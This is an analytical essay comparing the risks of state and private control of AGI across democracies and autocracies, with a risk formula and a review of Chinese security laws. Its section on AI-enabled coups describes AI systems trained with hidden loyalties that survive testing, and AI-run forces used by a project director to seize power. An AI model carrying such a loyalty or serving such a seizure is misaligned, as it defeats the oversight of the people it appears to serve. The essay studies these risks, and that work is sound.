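# State or private control of AGI: how the type of political regime changes which is riskier

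## What state control and private control of AGI mean, and why regime type matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Whoever controls it could use it to do much of the governing, policing and fighting that now requires large numbers of people. An ongoing question in AI governance is therefore whether it would be more dangerous for a state or a private company to control AGI. People who ask this usually assume, without saying so, that the setting is a liberal democracy, where the state and the company are separate and either can refuse the other.

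Two disputes in 2026 show how much the political setting matters. In the United States, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued the government after a quarrel over the models' possible use for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. By September, one federal court had ruled for the company and another for the Pentagon, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). China's government blocked the American firm Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that began in China and later became a Singapore company, and Meta set about undoing the deal, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Both disputes involved a private company, but Anthropic could make its government defend itself in court, while Chinese officials decided who could own Manus even after it had formally left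 China.

### Owning an AI system and controlling it

Legal ownership means holding the shares, patents and servers behind an AI system. Effective control is the power to decide what engineers train the system to do, who may use it and when it stops running. Who could misuse an AGI depends on who has effective control, whether or not they legally own it.

Power over training has the broadest effect. Someone with it can tell engineers to add refusals, remove them, or make the system obey one person above everyone else, and later users may never find out. Whoever controls access decides which ministry, army or customer gets the system, and in which version. Power over shutdown matters most in a crisis, when the people running the servers may be the last who can stop an operation already under way.

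Different people can hold these powers. When a ministry rents a model from a company, the ministry's staff decide what to ask of it each day, while the company still decides how the next version will behave. That division was central to the September ruling against Anthropic. Huamani quotes the majority opinion as finding that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the Pentagon thought its contract allowed. When a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it gives up control over access and shutdown that day and keeps only a say over the successor.

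State control of AGI means that officials have the final say over training, access and shutdown, even when the company objects. Private control means that a company or its owner has the final say, even when the government objects. Outsiders can tell which of the two a country has only when the government and the company disagree, because a company that has always complied may have agreed every time or may never have had a choice.

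Nationalisation is the most visible route to state control, but probably not the most likely. A government can also gain control of a company without changing who owns it, by becoming its main customer, threatening its licence, taking a board seat, or sending officials to ask for regular briefings while hinting at what the law would let them do next. Private control may mean control by a board, by dispersed shareholders, or by one founder with most of the votes. These arrangements differ in accountability, since a board may be able to dismiss the chief executive, while a controlling founder may answer to nobody.

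### The harm under comparison

The risk considered here is that people will use AGI to seize power, entrench those who already have it, or repress those who object. Coups, purges and mass surveillance have always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom refuse, leak or desert. AGI could remove that check. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power using AI in place of human supporters, and that group could be in a government or a company. An AI that escapes everyone's control is a separate danger, and whether state or private control is safer may be different for that danger.

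Repression with AI already occurs in democracies as well as dictatorships. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six existing systems from conception to current use, including the private company Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States, live facial recognition vans in Britain, Israel's Lavender, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. They found that the features that enable authoritarian practices varied less by regime than they had expected. Both democracies and autocracies had these features, though in different combinations. The features were administrative data pooled for police use, gaps in regulation that fail to deter misuse, staff who ignore the procedures meant to keep a human in charge, and data fields that identify members of protected groups.

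This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks regime type settles the question, but it is more limited than the paper's title might suggest. The researchers chose systems already classed as surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and compared their design and deployment but not their scale, purpose or impact. Six cases chosen this way can show that elections do not stop officials from buying the tools of repression, but they cannot show that citizens of the six countries run equal risks, or that a person targeted by a British facial recognition van has the same means of fighting back as one targeted by the Chinese platform.

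### Four classes of regime

A regime type is the set of written and unwritten rules that determine who governs a country and how they can be removed. The most widely used classification comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project centred on the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) turned those ratings into four classes, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) assigned every country to one of them as of the end of 2025.

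| Class | What puts a country in it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; courts and a legislature that constrain the executive; civil liberties and equality before the law | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with enough freedom of speech and association to give them meaning, but weaker limits on the executive or weaker rule of law | United States |
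| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive and the legislature that fall short of free and fair | Russia |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the chief executive or for the legislature, or no real competition in them | China, United Arab Emirates |

A country counts as a democracy only if it meets three conditions. Experts must rate its elections above 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, both for being truly multiparty and for being free and fair. It must also score above 0.5 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines 41 indicators of suffrage, free expression, freedom of association and the like. An autocracy in these terms is a regime whose rulers cannot be removed through free and fair elections. Closed autocracies include both China, where a party rules, and Gulf states where families rule, and this difference matters a good deal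 to who exactly would hold an AGI.

Electoral autocracy is also a wide class, which at the end of 2025 included Russia, India, Hungary and Singapore. *Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2010) describes a narrower type of regime, in which elections are the accepted route to office and the opposition contests them seriously, but those in power abuse the state so heavily that the contest is unfair. The abuse must violate at least one of three things: free elections, broad civil liberties, or a reasonably level playing field in money, media and law. V-Dem counts these regimes, also known as hybrid regimes, as autocracies, but their rulers can lose elections, as they did in Nicaragua in 1990 and Kenya in 2002. Levitsky and Way call a regime fully authoritarian if the opposition has no viable legal route to executive power, even if the government still holds elections. V-Dem's class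 covers both kinds, so Russia's classification as an electoral autocracy doesn't show whether its rulers could lose an election.

Four of V-Dem's principal investigators call the cut-off points between these classes arbitrary, in a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' findings. They warn that countries in the same class may be quite different, while countries just either side of a boundary may be nearly alike.

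This warning matters most for the United States. V-Dem classed it as a liberal democracy for over fifty years, until its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025 and it lost that status. V-Dem's report marks it as an upper-bound case, which means that the margin of error extends into the liberal democracy class. Its ratings for clean elections date from 2024, because experts reassess them only in election years. *Competitive Authoritarianism in America* (Levitsky and Way, 2026) places the country lower, arguing that it has slid into the hybrid class, though modestly and reversibly. Japan is clearly a liberal democracy and China a closed autocracy, but the class of the United States is disputed.

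### Where the frontier labs are

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Nearly all frontier labs are American or Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States. Private investors own most of their shares, although OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave a non-profit foundation the right to appoint its board. Private investors also own most of China's best-known developers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba and Tencent are listed on stock exchanges. Most formally state-owned developers are further from the frontier. They include the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, and Sberbank, which is majority-owned by the Russian state. Private firms in Japan and South Korea train their own models. Taiwan's main role is making the chips that the leading labs use.

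Classifying countries by who owns their AI labs puts China with the United States and apart from the Emirates, while classifying them by regime type puts China with the Emirates. The two classifications lead to opposite conclusions about whether a Chinese lab counts as private or state-controlled, and most of the argument over state and private AGI depends on which one an analyst trusts.

Liberal democracies, the setting people usually assume in this debate, are also rarer than they seem. Nord and colleagues count 31 among 179 countries, home to 7% of the world's people. They no longer classify the United States, which has the leading frontier labs, as a liberal democracy.

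### What makes a company private

A share in a company gives its owner rights that courts will enforce, such as the right to appoint managers, refuse a sale, or keep strangers away from the servers. An ordinary working court is enough to enforce these rights against a competitor. Enforcing them against the government also requires a judge whom the government cannot punish for the verdict, officials who obey the verdict, and tax inspectors and licensing offices that do not retaliate afterwards.

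V-Dem's rules for liberal democracy come close to listing these requirements. Lührmann and colleagues explain that a democracy counts as liberal only if experts rate it above 3 out of 4 for access to justice, above 3 out of 4 for transparent laws that officials enforce predictably, and above 0.8 out of 1 on an index of limits on the executive and protection of civil liberties. These criteria include much of what lets a company stand up to its government, so companies in liberal democracies are more independent partly by definition. Evidence about how much more independent they are has to come from what happens when particular firms refuse government demands.

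Where those requirements fail, property can stay in private names while rulers control how it is used. Levitsky and Way collected examples from the 1990s and 2000s, many from the media, the business that rulers then had most to gain from controlling. In Alberto Fujimori's Peru, the state intelligence service signed contracts with private television stations, paying up to $1.5 million a month to limit coverage of the opposition. In Malaysia, people and firms linked to the governing coalition controlled every major private newspaper. Ukrainian tax authorities routinely targeted businesses that financed the opposition, and a former head of the country's security service described the rule for owners: "If you are disloyal, you or your business will be quashed immediately."

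Government control through a private owner is hard to see. A government that shuts down a newspaper openly violates civil liberties, but one that controls the same paper through a friendly proprietor may break no recognisable rule. Levitsky and Way give this contrast as a reason to treat whether the playing field is level as a separate test. Similarly, the world would notice if a government seized an AI lab's data centre, but if the lab's owner complied because they understood the consequences of refusing, the company's accounts, board and public statements could all stay the same.

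The distinction between state and private control can also break down when a business owner holds public office. Under President Leonid Kuchma in Ukraine, the head of the presidential administration also owned a popular television station, and from his government office he sent all the major stations instructions on how to cover events. Neither law nor the courts kept the state separate from private business, so there is no good answer to whether the state controlled the media or a media owner had taken over part of the state. In such a country, the same few people may control an AGI whether the state or a private firm holds it.

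Taiwan shows that the meaning of "private" can also change within one country. Levitsky and Way count it among the competitive authoritarian regimes of the years after the Cold War, when the ruling Kuomintang used its control of the state to build a business empire worth about $4.5 billion. The businesses helped keep the government in office by earning profits of $200 million to $500 million a year, which let the party outspend its opponents by more than fifty to one at elections. V-Dem now classifies Taiwan as a liberal democracy, and a Taiwanese company that wants to refuse a government demand can go to courts that rate among the more independent in the world.

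## How to set up the comparison, with a democracy as the starting case

Most arguments for state or private control of AGI concern democracies, usually the United States. Each depends on a fact about the government that may not be true in other countries.

### Arguments for the state

The most direct argument for state control comes from *AGI and World Government* (2026), an essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. The essay considers an extreme scenario in which AGI speeds up AI research so much that the first project to build it soon has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The project could then automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system, which would in effect make whoever ran it a world government.

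Nobody designed company boards to hold that kind of power, and no board has ever held it. An AGI built by a company would by default answer either to the chief executive, who would then rule alone, or to the company's governing bodies. In the second case, the chief executive might still outwit the directors, collude with them, or ignore them once AGI had made their cooperation unnecessary. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders, a small fraction of society, would have the final say. Democratic governments at least have experience of political power and a better claim to it. Forethought adds that a government would probably step in anyway once a company got close to AGI, and would then have to set up its own project in haste.

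Forethought says it holds these conclusions weakly. It claims only that the world-government scenario makes a state project more desirable, and leaves open whether such a project is best overall. It also wants several democracies to run the project together, so that the others could oppose any government that became more authoritarian. The argument is much weaker for a project that one government runs alone.

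### Arguments for the company

The same essay contains a good argument for the other side. A company is less likely than a government to become a world government, because its own state starts with far more armed force, can monitor the company, and can take it over or threaten to. A government project does not face these limits. Foreign powers might still restrain it by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment, but that check is more dangerous.

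How much a state's power to take over an AGI company protects people depends on the type of state. In a democracy, a takeover moves AGI from a chief executive to officials whom judges and voters can restrain. The people who take control in an autocracy can't be voted out, so the company's inability to resist them adds to the danger.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether the United States and its allies should merge their AI projects. Forethought stresses that it is very unsure, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Rival labs have the expertise to notice each other's malpractice and a commercial reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their systems, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A merged project would probably be closer to the government too, since a president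 with limited time can work more closely with one lab than with several. Officials could replace some of these protections with rules, such as letting many companies sell access to the project's models, but they could also repeal those rules. Much of this argument also applies to a private monopoly, because it is mainly an argument against having a single project.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI to companies that follow rules set by the host government and whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. Bostrom disputes that a state project would be more representative. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a US national project would exclude everyone else, even if all Americans had an equal say in it. On the Gini scale of inequality, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same)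 to 1 (one person has everything), Bostrom puts such a project at about 0.96 and world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. That gap is small, and wide share ownership does not mean that small shareholders could stop a chief executive.

Bostrom's point about vetoes matters more for the risk of a coup. If a company and a government both have significant power over AGI, each can block the other. A secret state project may have no such check. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president.

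To stop the government from taking the company, Bostrom suggests pledges and treaties against nationalisation, keeping some data centres and models abroad, and encouraging political and business elites to buy shares. Engineers could also design the data centres to shut down unless enough foreign countries kept sending a coded signal. But these protections conflict with the safeguard in Forethought's essay, because a state that cannot seize a company also cannot protect the public from its chief executive. The protections also work best where property rights are already secure. Bostrom writes that any technologically capable country could host such a company, but one of the plan's main attractions is that it relies on well-established property law, which many countries lack.

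Both sides may be right about different dangers. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, borrow an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to keep order and a state strong enough to crush society. AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, because better surveillance could make the state despotic, while powerful AI in private hands could leave it unable to govern. If this is correct, the safer form of control depends on whether the state or private actors are already too strong. In most autocracies the state is already too strong, so an argument for protecting an existing balance does not apply there.

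### How a few people could use AGI to take over

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence in the United States, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of what they might do with it. It identifies three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

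Singular loyalty means that AI systems openly obey one person or a small group. Suppose an army replaces some of its soldiers with robots during a war scare, and the president, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but never settle which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. A coup would not require a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

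An AI system with a secret loyalty seems to serve an institution but actually serves someone else. The person most likely to create one is the head of a leading AI company, who could replace human researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to hide a loyalty in the next generation of models. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually an army would buy equipment that ran on one of these models. Military testers might miss the loyalty, particularly if the company's AI was much better than theirs.

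Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the best systems for designing weapons, hacking or planning strategy. These people might be executives who keep the strongest model to themselves, or officials who restrict it on security grounds. They could threaten a country even if its army used no autonomous weapons, because they could secretly build their own force in automated factories.

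These three dangers can also combine. In one of the report's scenarios, the US government merges frontier AI development into a single project. Its director replaces the human staff with AI systems that obey only the director, and uses them to make the army's drones and tanks secretly loyal to the director too. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director surrounds the White House with robots and takes power. The AGI was in a state project throughout, and the president was a victim. An estimate of the danger from state control therefore has to include the danger from the people who run the project, as well as from the head of state.

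Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that their account of the threat applies to any political system. They designed their remedies for democracies, though they say many of the principles apply more widely. They want legislators from all major parties to know what the best models can do, independent auditors to look for secret loyalties, and legal protection for whistleblowers. They also suggest that courts might be able to veto orders to military AI. These remedies need people who can say no to the government. Where the ruler picks the legislators, judges and auditors, a country could formally adopt every remedy and be little safer. Their advice to buy military AI from several suppliers may transfer better to autocracies, because an autocrat also has reason to fear that a single supplier might be plotting a coup.

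### A formula for comparing the risks

These arguments are mostly about who would be more dangerous with AGI. For a particular country, it also matters whether the state or company that starts with AGI would keep it. Four probabilities cover both questions:

- **Firm risk (F)** is the chance that someone uses AGI to seize or entrench unchecked power if an independent firm has effective control.
- **State risk (S)** is the same chance if the state has effective control.
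- **Takeover chance (q)** is the chance that the state gains effective control of an AGI that a private firm built.
- **Capture chance (c)** is the chance that a private firm or magnate gains effective control of an AGI that the state nominally holds.

Suppose that a country leaves AGI to a private firm. The state takes control with probability q, and the risk is then S. Otherwise the firm keeps control, and the risk is F. The total is:

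Risk under private control = qS + (1 − q)F

If the country gives AGI to the state instead, a firm captures it with probability c, and the risk is then F. Otherwise the risk is S:

Risk under state control = (1 − c)S + cF

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1 − q − c)F − (1 − q − c)S, which simplifies to:

Private minus state = (1 − q − c)(F − S)

A positive result means private control is riskier. The second bracket, F − S, compares how dangerous a firm and the state would be with AGI, which is what people usually argue about. The first bracket measures how much the country's choice affects who ends up with AGI. A firm ends up in control with probability 1 − q if the country chose private control, and with probability c if it chose state control. The difference is 1 − q − c.

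The numbers in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the formula works.

| | S | F | q | c | Risk under private control | Risk under state control | Private minus state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.05 | +0.08 |
| Autocracy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.585 | 0.6 | −0.015 |
| Hybrid regime | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.01 |

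In the invented democracy, private control is riskier by 8 percentage points because F is set above S, as someone persuaded by Forethought's worries about chief executives might do. Someone who fears a secret state project more could swap the two numbers, which would make private control safer by 8 points.

In the autocracy, choosing private control lowers the risk by only 1.5 points, from 60% to 58.5%. An independent firm would be half as dangerous as the state, but it has only a 5% chance of staying independent. The difference is similarly small in the hybrid regime, because the state often takes over private AGI and magnates often capture state AGI, so the same people may well end up in charge whichever the country chose.

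As q + c approaches 1, the difference in risk between private and state control approaches zero, however large both risks are, so a result near zero does not show that a country is safe. In the autocracy, making the firm truly independent would help far more than choosing between state and private control. If q fell from 0.95 to 0.5, the risk under private control would fall from 58.5% to 45%. If q + c exceeded 1, the choice would backfire, because giving AGI to the state would make a firm more likely to end up with it.

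### How low is the takeover chance in a democracy?

A q of 0.2 may be too low even for a democracy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have taken authority over the national security uses of every civilian technology that changed the balance of state power, and that AI is following the same path. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, a LessWrong post, argues that existing laws let governments take control of AGI, and that informal steering is easier still. Bostrom gives weapons makers as a current example. The US government owns no stake in most of them, but it is their main customer, decides who gets security clearances, places its own staff in their facilities and can order them to put its contracts first.

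Recent events point the same way. Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI accepted government supervision of the release of its GPT-5.6 model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to frontier models without warning, and concludes that the producing state grants such access as a privilege. Both cases concern who may use a model, so they are weaker evidence that officials could decide how a company trains its next one, which effective control would also require. Still, if q were 0.7 in the invented democracy, the gap between private and state control would shrink from 8 points to 3.

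Setting c at zero for a democracy is another simplification. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts on the future of AI, and 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. Leverage is much less than capture, and a c of 0.1 would only reduce the original gap from 8 points to 7.

### Limits of the formula

Nobody has measured any of these four probabilities. Ordinary coups are common enough to study statistically; Forethought counts more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), for example, uses data from many countries to separate the rewards of joining a coup from the strength of the regime and the quality of the plotters' information. No one has yet staged a coup with AGI, so there is no similar record. Davidson gives estimates for the next 5 and 30 years in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI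 Could Help Overthrow Governments with Tom Davidson*, but these are his personal judgements. The formula is more useful for finding which assumption two people disagree about than for producing a reliable number.

S and F also combine different kinds of harm. A military coup happens on a particular day, but an elected leader may dismantle the limits on the office over many years. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson calls the slower process a fuzzier concept, since observers may agree only near the end that it was a coup. In an autocracy the rulers already have largely unchecked power, so S there is mostly the chance that AGI will make their rule permanent. Its citizens would lose the hope of gaining freedoms, whereas citizens of a democracy would lose freedoms they already have. One could define S and F as probability multiplied by severity without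 changing the algebra, but someone would then have to decide how much worse one of these losses is than the other.

The formula also treats a state that seizes AGI as no more dangerous than one that planned to run it from the start. If Forethought is right that a hurried takeover would produce a worse project, private control carries an extra risk equal to q times the harm from haste. If haste adds 2 points to S, the extra risk in the autocracy is 1.9 points, enough to make state control look slightly safer. The main result is so close to zero that small effects the formula omits can reverse it.

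With several rival firms instead of one, more people might try to seize power, but more people also have AI good enough to catch or resist them. The report on AI-enabled coups rates the risk as much higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several. Competition also gives a leader with rivals close behind less time to test its safeguards. A government might take over one lab and leave the rest alone, so one value of q may not fit the whole industry. The formula also can't represent shared control, as in Bostrom's mutual veto, where a coup might need both the company and the government to take part.

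### Tests to apply to a country

The four probabilities depend on facts that an outsider can investigate, at least in part. These are the tests to apply, in order:

1. **Can a company refuse the government?** Look for companies that said no and kept operating. If there are several, q is lower.
2. **Can the government take control without passing a law?** Board seats, contracts and threats to a licence can raise q even where the courts work well.
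3. **Can the company leave?** Moving the founders, staff and models abroad lowers q, but only if the government cannot stop them or undo the move, as China did with Manus.
4. **Do foreign governments have a hold on the company?** A foreign ruler who supplies its money, chips or data centres may influence how it uses AGI, which changes F.
5. **Do private companies limit the government at all?** If they mostly do what the ruler wants, F may be close to S even without a takeover.
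6. **Who controls the state?** S depends on whether that is an elected government, a party, an army, a family or one person. If business owners control parts of the state, c is higher too.
7. **Could the government change?** AGI may outlast the people who first control it, so S should cover likely future governments as well as the present one.

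## Whether a Chinese company can legally refuse the state

Since 2014, China has passed or revised a series of national security laws, several of which oblige private companies to help the police and intelligence services, a duty lawyers call compelled assistance. For an AI company, this could mean handing over data, letting officers into a data centre, or doing work its engineers object to. Scholars disagree about how far these duties reach. The laws contain some limits, but a company could rely on them only if someone were willing to enforce them against the state.

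### Five security laws

The best known is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), the country's first public law on its intelligence services. The same legislature passed the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) and revised the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The latest version of the Cybersecurity Law has been in force since January, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it as *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The fifth is the State Secrets Law, which dates from 1988 and which the legislature last revised in 2024. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a Swedish guide to the intelligence law, explains how that law fits with the other four.

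| Law | Who must comply | What officials can demand | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | Every organisation and citizen | Support and cooperation (Articles 7 and 14); entry to premises and access to files (16); temporary use of buildings and communications equipment (17) | For obstruction, up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if it amounts to a crime (28) |
| Counter-Espionage Law | Every organisation and citizen | Help with counter-espionage (8); inspection of electronic equipment and software (25); documents and data (26); truthful answers in espionage inquiries (32) | Seizure of equipment if its owner fails to fix a security risk (25); fines under the Data Security Law for withholding data |
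| Data Security Law | Any organisation or person holding the data | Data for national security or criminal investigations (35) | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for the organisation, and up to 100,000 for the managers responsible (48) |
| Cybersecurity Law | Anyone who owns or runs a network, or provides services through one | Technical support for police and state security (30); removal of banned content (49 and 52) | For leaving banned content up, as much as 10 million yuan and loss of the operating licence (69) |
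| State Secrets Law | Citizens and companies, among others | Protection of state secrets | Legal action against anyone who endangers them |

Article 7 of the intelligence law places a general duty on everyone, and Article 14 lets an agency turn it into a specific demand. Du and Yu (2020) summarise Article 14 as a power to require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation". An early draft listed the kinds of body that had to help, including companies, but the final version just refers to organisations. Carlsson thinks the drafters made this change so that no type of organisation would fall outside the law. The law also covers foreign companies' operations in China, but not their parent companies abroad.

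None of these laws was written for AGI, but their terms are broad enough to cover it. A model's trained parameters are electronic data. A data centre is a building full of communications equipment, so intelligence officers could requisition it under Article 17, as long as they later returned it and paid compensation. Article 36 of the Counter-Espionage Law also lets the authorities order internet companies to suspend a service or remove an app when they find a spying or hacking risk. Officials therefore have legal ways to access a model and to shut it down, which are two of the three powers that make up effective control. The law is less explicit about the third, power over training, which depends on whether "support" includes building or altering a model.

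The fines for refusing are small. The maximum for withholding data is about $74,000, which is little for a company that spends many millions on training a model. Detention and the loss of a licence are much stronger threats, because detention punishes particular people and losing a licence stops the business.

Secrecy rules make it harder for staff to object in public. Article 7 requires anyone who learns about intelligence work to keep it secret. Carlsson notes that recent revisions also created a category of "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. An engineer who found that officials had ordered a hidden loyalty built into a model would risk punishment for warning anyone outside the company. Several safeguards against AI-enabled coups depend on people being free to give such warnings.

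### How a company could object

Under the Counter-Espionage Law, officers need approval from a senior state security official at city level or above before they inspect a company's equipment or take its data. They do not need a judge's warrant, so the agency that wants the data also decides whether the demand is justified.

Article 27 of the intelligence law gives any person or organisation the right to report officers who exceed their powers. The authority that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, and nobody may retaliate. However, the article does not give a company a hearing before a judge or suspend the officers' demand during the investigation.

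Chinese administrative law allows companies, at least on paper, to challenge fines and seizures in court. Court review usually comes after officials have acted, when the state may already have a copy of the model.

### Registration and political limits on AI services

AI companies also need the goodwill of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It licenses AI services for the domestic market, regulates data leaving the country and can order companies to withdraw products (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*).

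The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. The Cybersecurity Law also requires companies to remove banned content, and failing to do so carries the heaviest fines in the table.

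When the search company Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in 2023, outside observers predicted that censorship would hold it back. Tests by researchers and journalists in the following months confirmed their concerns, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026). But DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have since built models that compete internationally, so political limits have not kept Chinese labs from the frontier.

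Censorship is evidence that the state can influence how private companies' models behave without owning the companies. It is weaker evidence that the state controls training, because a company can block forbidden answers with a filter around the model, and someone with the underlying model could run it without that filter. Teaching a model to obey a particular official would require much deeper state involvement.

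The rules also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a lab that used an AGI only internally, for instance to speed up its own research, would not need to register it. The regulator might then have no formal reason to examine the system when it was most useful for seizing power. Officials may still find out about it through Party organisations inside companies or through state shareholdings.

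### The dispute over Article 7

Foreign critics often read Article 7 as an unlimited duty to spy. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, argues that the provision made cooperation with the intelligence services compulsory for all Chinese people everywhere. Tanner (2017), an American defence analyst, makes a more careful case in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, calling the new obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and arguing that they move citizens from defending against foreign spies to taking part in intelligence work themselves. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) similarly warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese employees of American companies to help Chinese intelligence.

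Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, defended China's National Intelligence Law in the *Financial Times*, arguing that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China’s National Intelligence Law* (2019) replied that China has a bloody history of asking ordinary citizens to defend the country against unspecified threats. That history is a good reason to worry about how officials might use the law, but it does not settle what Article 7 means.

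Jeremy Daum, who edits the website China Law Translate, made the most detailed case for a narrow reading in 2024. He argued that it is far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make people gather or share information. The article requires cooperation only "in accordance with law", which might include China's privacy law. The penalties apply to people who obstruct intelligence work, so someone who merely declines to help may not have committed an offence. The law doesn't define intelligence, but under Article 11, agencies should collect information about threats to national security with some foreign involvement.

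These are real limits, but they would protect an AI lab less than they might protect an ordinary citizen. Almost any frontier lab has foreign users, competitors or chips, so officials could easily find a foreign connection. Article 2 also gives intelligence work very broad aims, including the protection of state power and economic development. The law does not explain how obstruction differs from refusal, and the police or state security officers who impose the detention would be the first to decide.

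Chinese companies have also argued that the law does not apply abroad. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei submitted an opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that the law did not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. But in 2019 the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, working from an English translation, concluded that the law applied to all Chinese citizens and could reach overseas subsidiaries. Carlsson adds that a Chinese parent company could instruct its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate. Even if Zhong Lun is right, its argument would not protect a lab whose researchers and servers are in China.

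### What enforcement shows

The most relevant recent case began on 10 September 2026, when the American company Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of secretly sending their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. Developers can use such answers to train a weaker model, a technique called distillation. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* then reported that China's Cyberspace Administration was investigating two of the seven, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, because they might have exposed sensitive user data.

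Stan puts the alleged campaigns at roughly 190 million exchanges, of which Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million, Moonshot for about 23 million and DeepSeek for more than 12.1 million. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Some of the forwarded requests concerned military facilities, according to ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026).

The regulator summoned all seven companies, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Officials went to both companies' offices and questioned executives and other staff to find out how serious the leak was, according to *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a summary of Western coverage by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The government feared that American officials might obtain Chinese military, police and business data. By late September the regulator had not announced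 a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

The inquiry concerned data protection, and there is no sign that either company had refused an order, so it did not test Article 7. A democracy's regulator might also question a company that had sent military information to a foreign competitor. It is more telling that the Chinese regulator could summon most of the country's leading AI developers within days, without going to court, and that none of them publicly contested it.

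The case also shows that the state does not always supervise its AI companies closely. The three largest campaigns took place between May and July, but the known inquiry began only after Anthropic described them in September. American law enforcement and intelligence agencies have said that the Chinese government may have known about the distillation. Even if it did, it seems not to have known or cared before the inquiry that its own secrets might be leaking. DeepSeek and Moonshot had enough independence to do something that alarmed the government, but they lost it once the government paid attention.

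There is less evidence that companies have actually spied under Article 7. In September 2026, unnamed American officials told Reuters that China collects signals intelligence with equipment hidden on ships of the Chinese company COSCO. The Institute for the Study of War considers this consistent with China's use of other civilian ships (*China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, 2026), but COSCO and the Chinese government deny the allegation. COSCO is state-owned, so the case would show little about private companies even if the officials are right.

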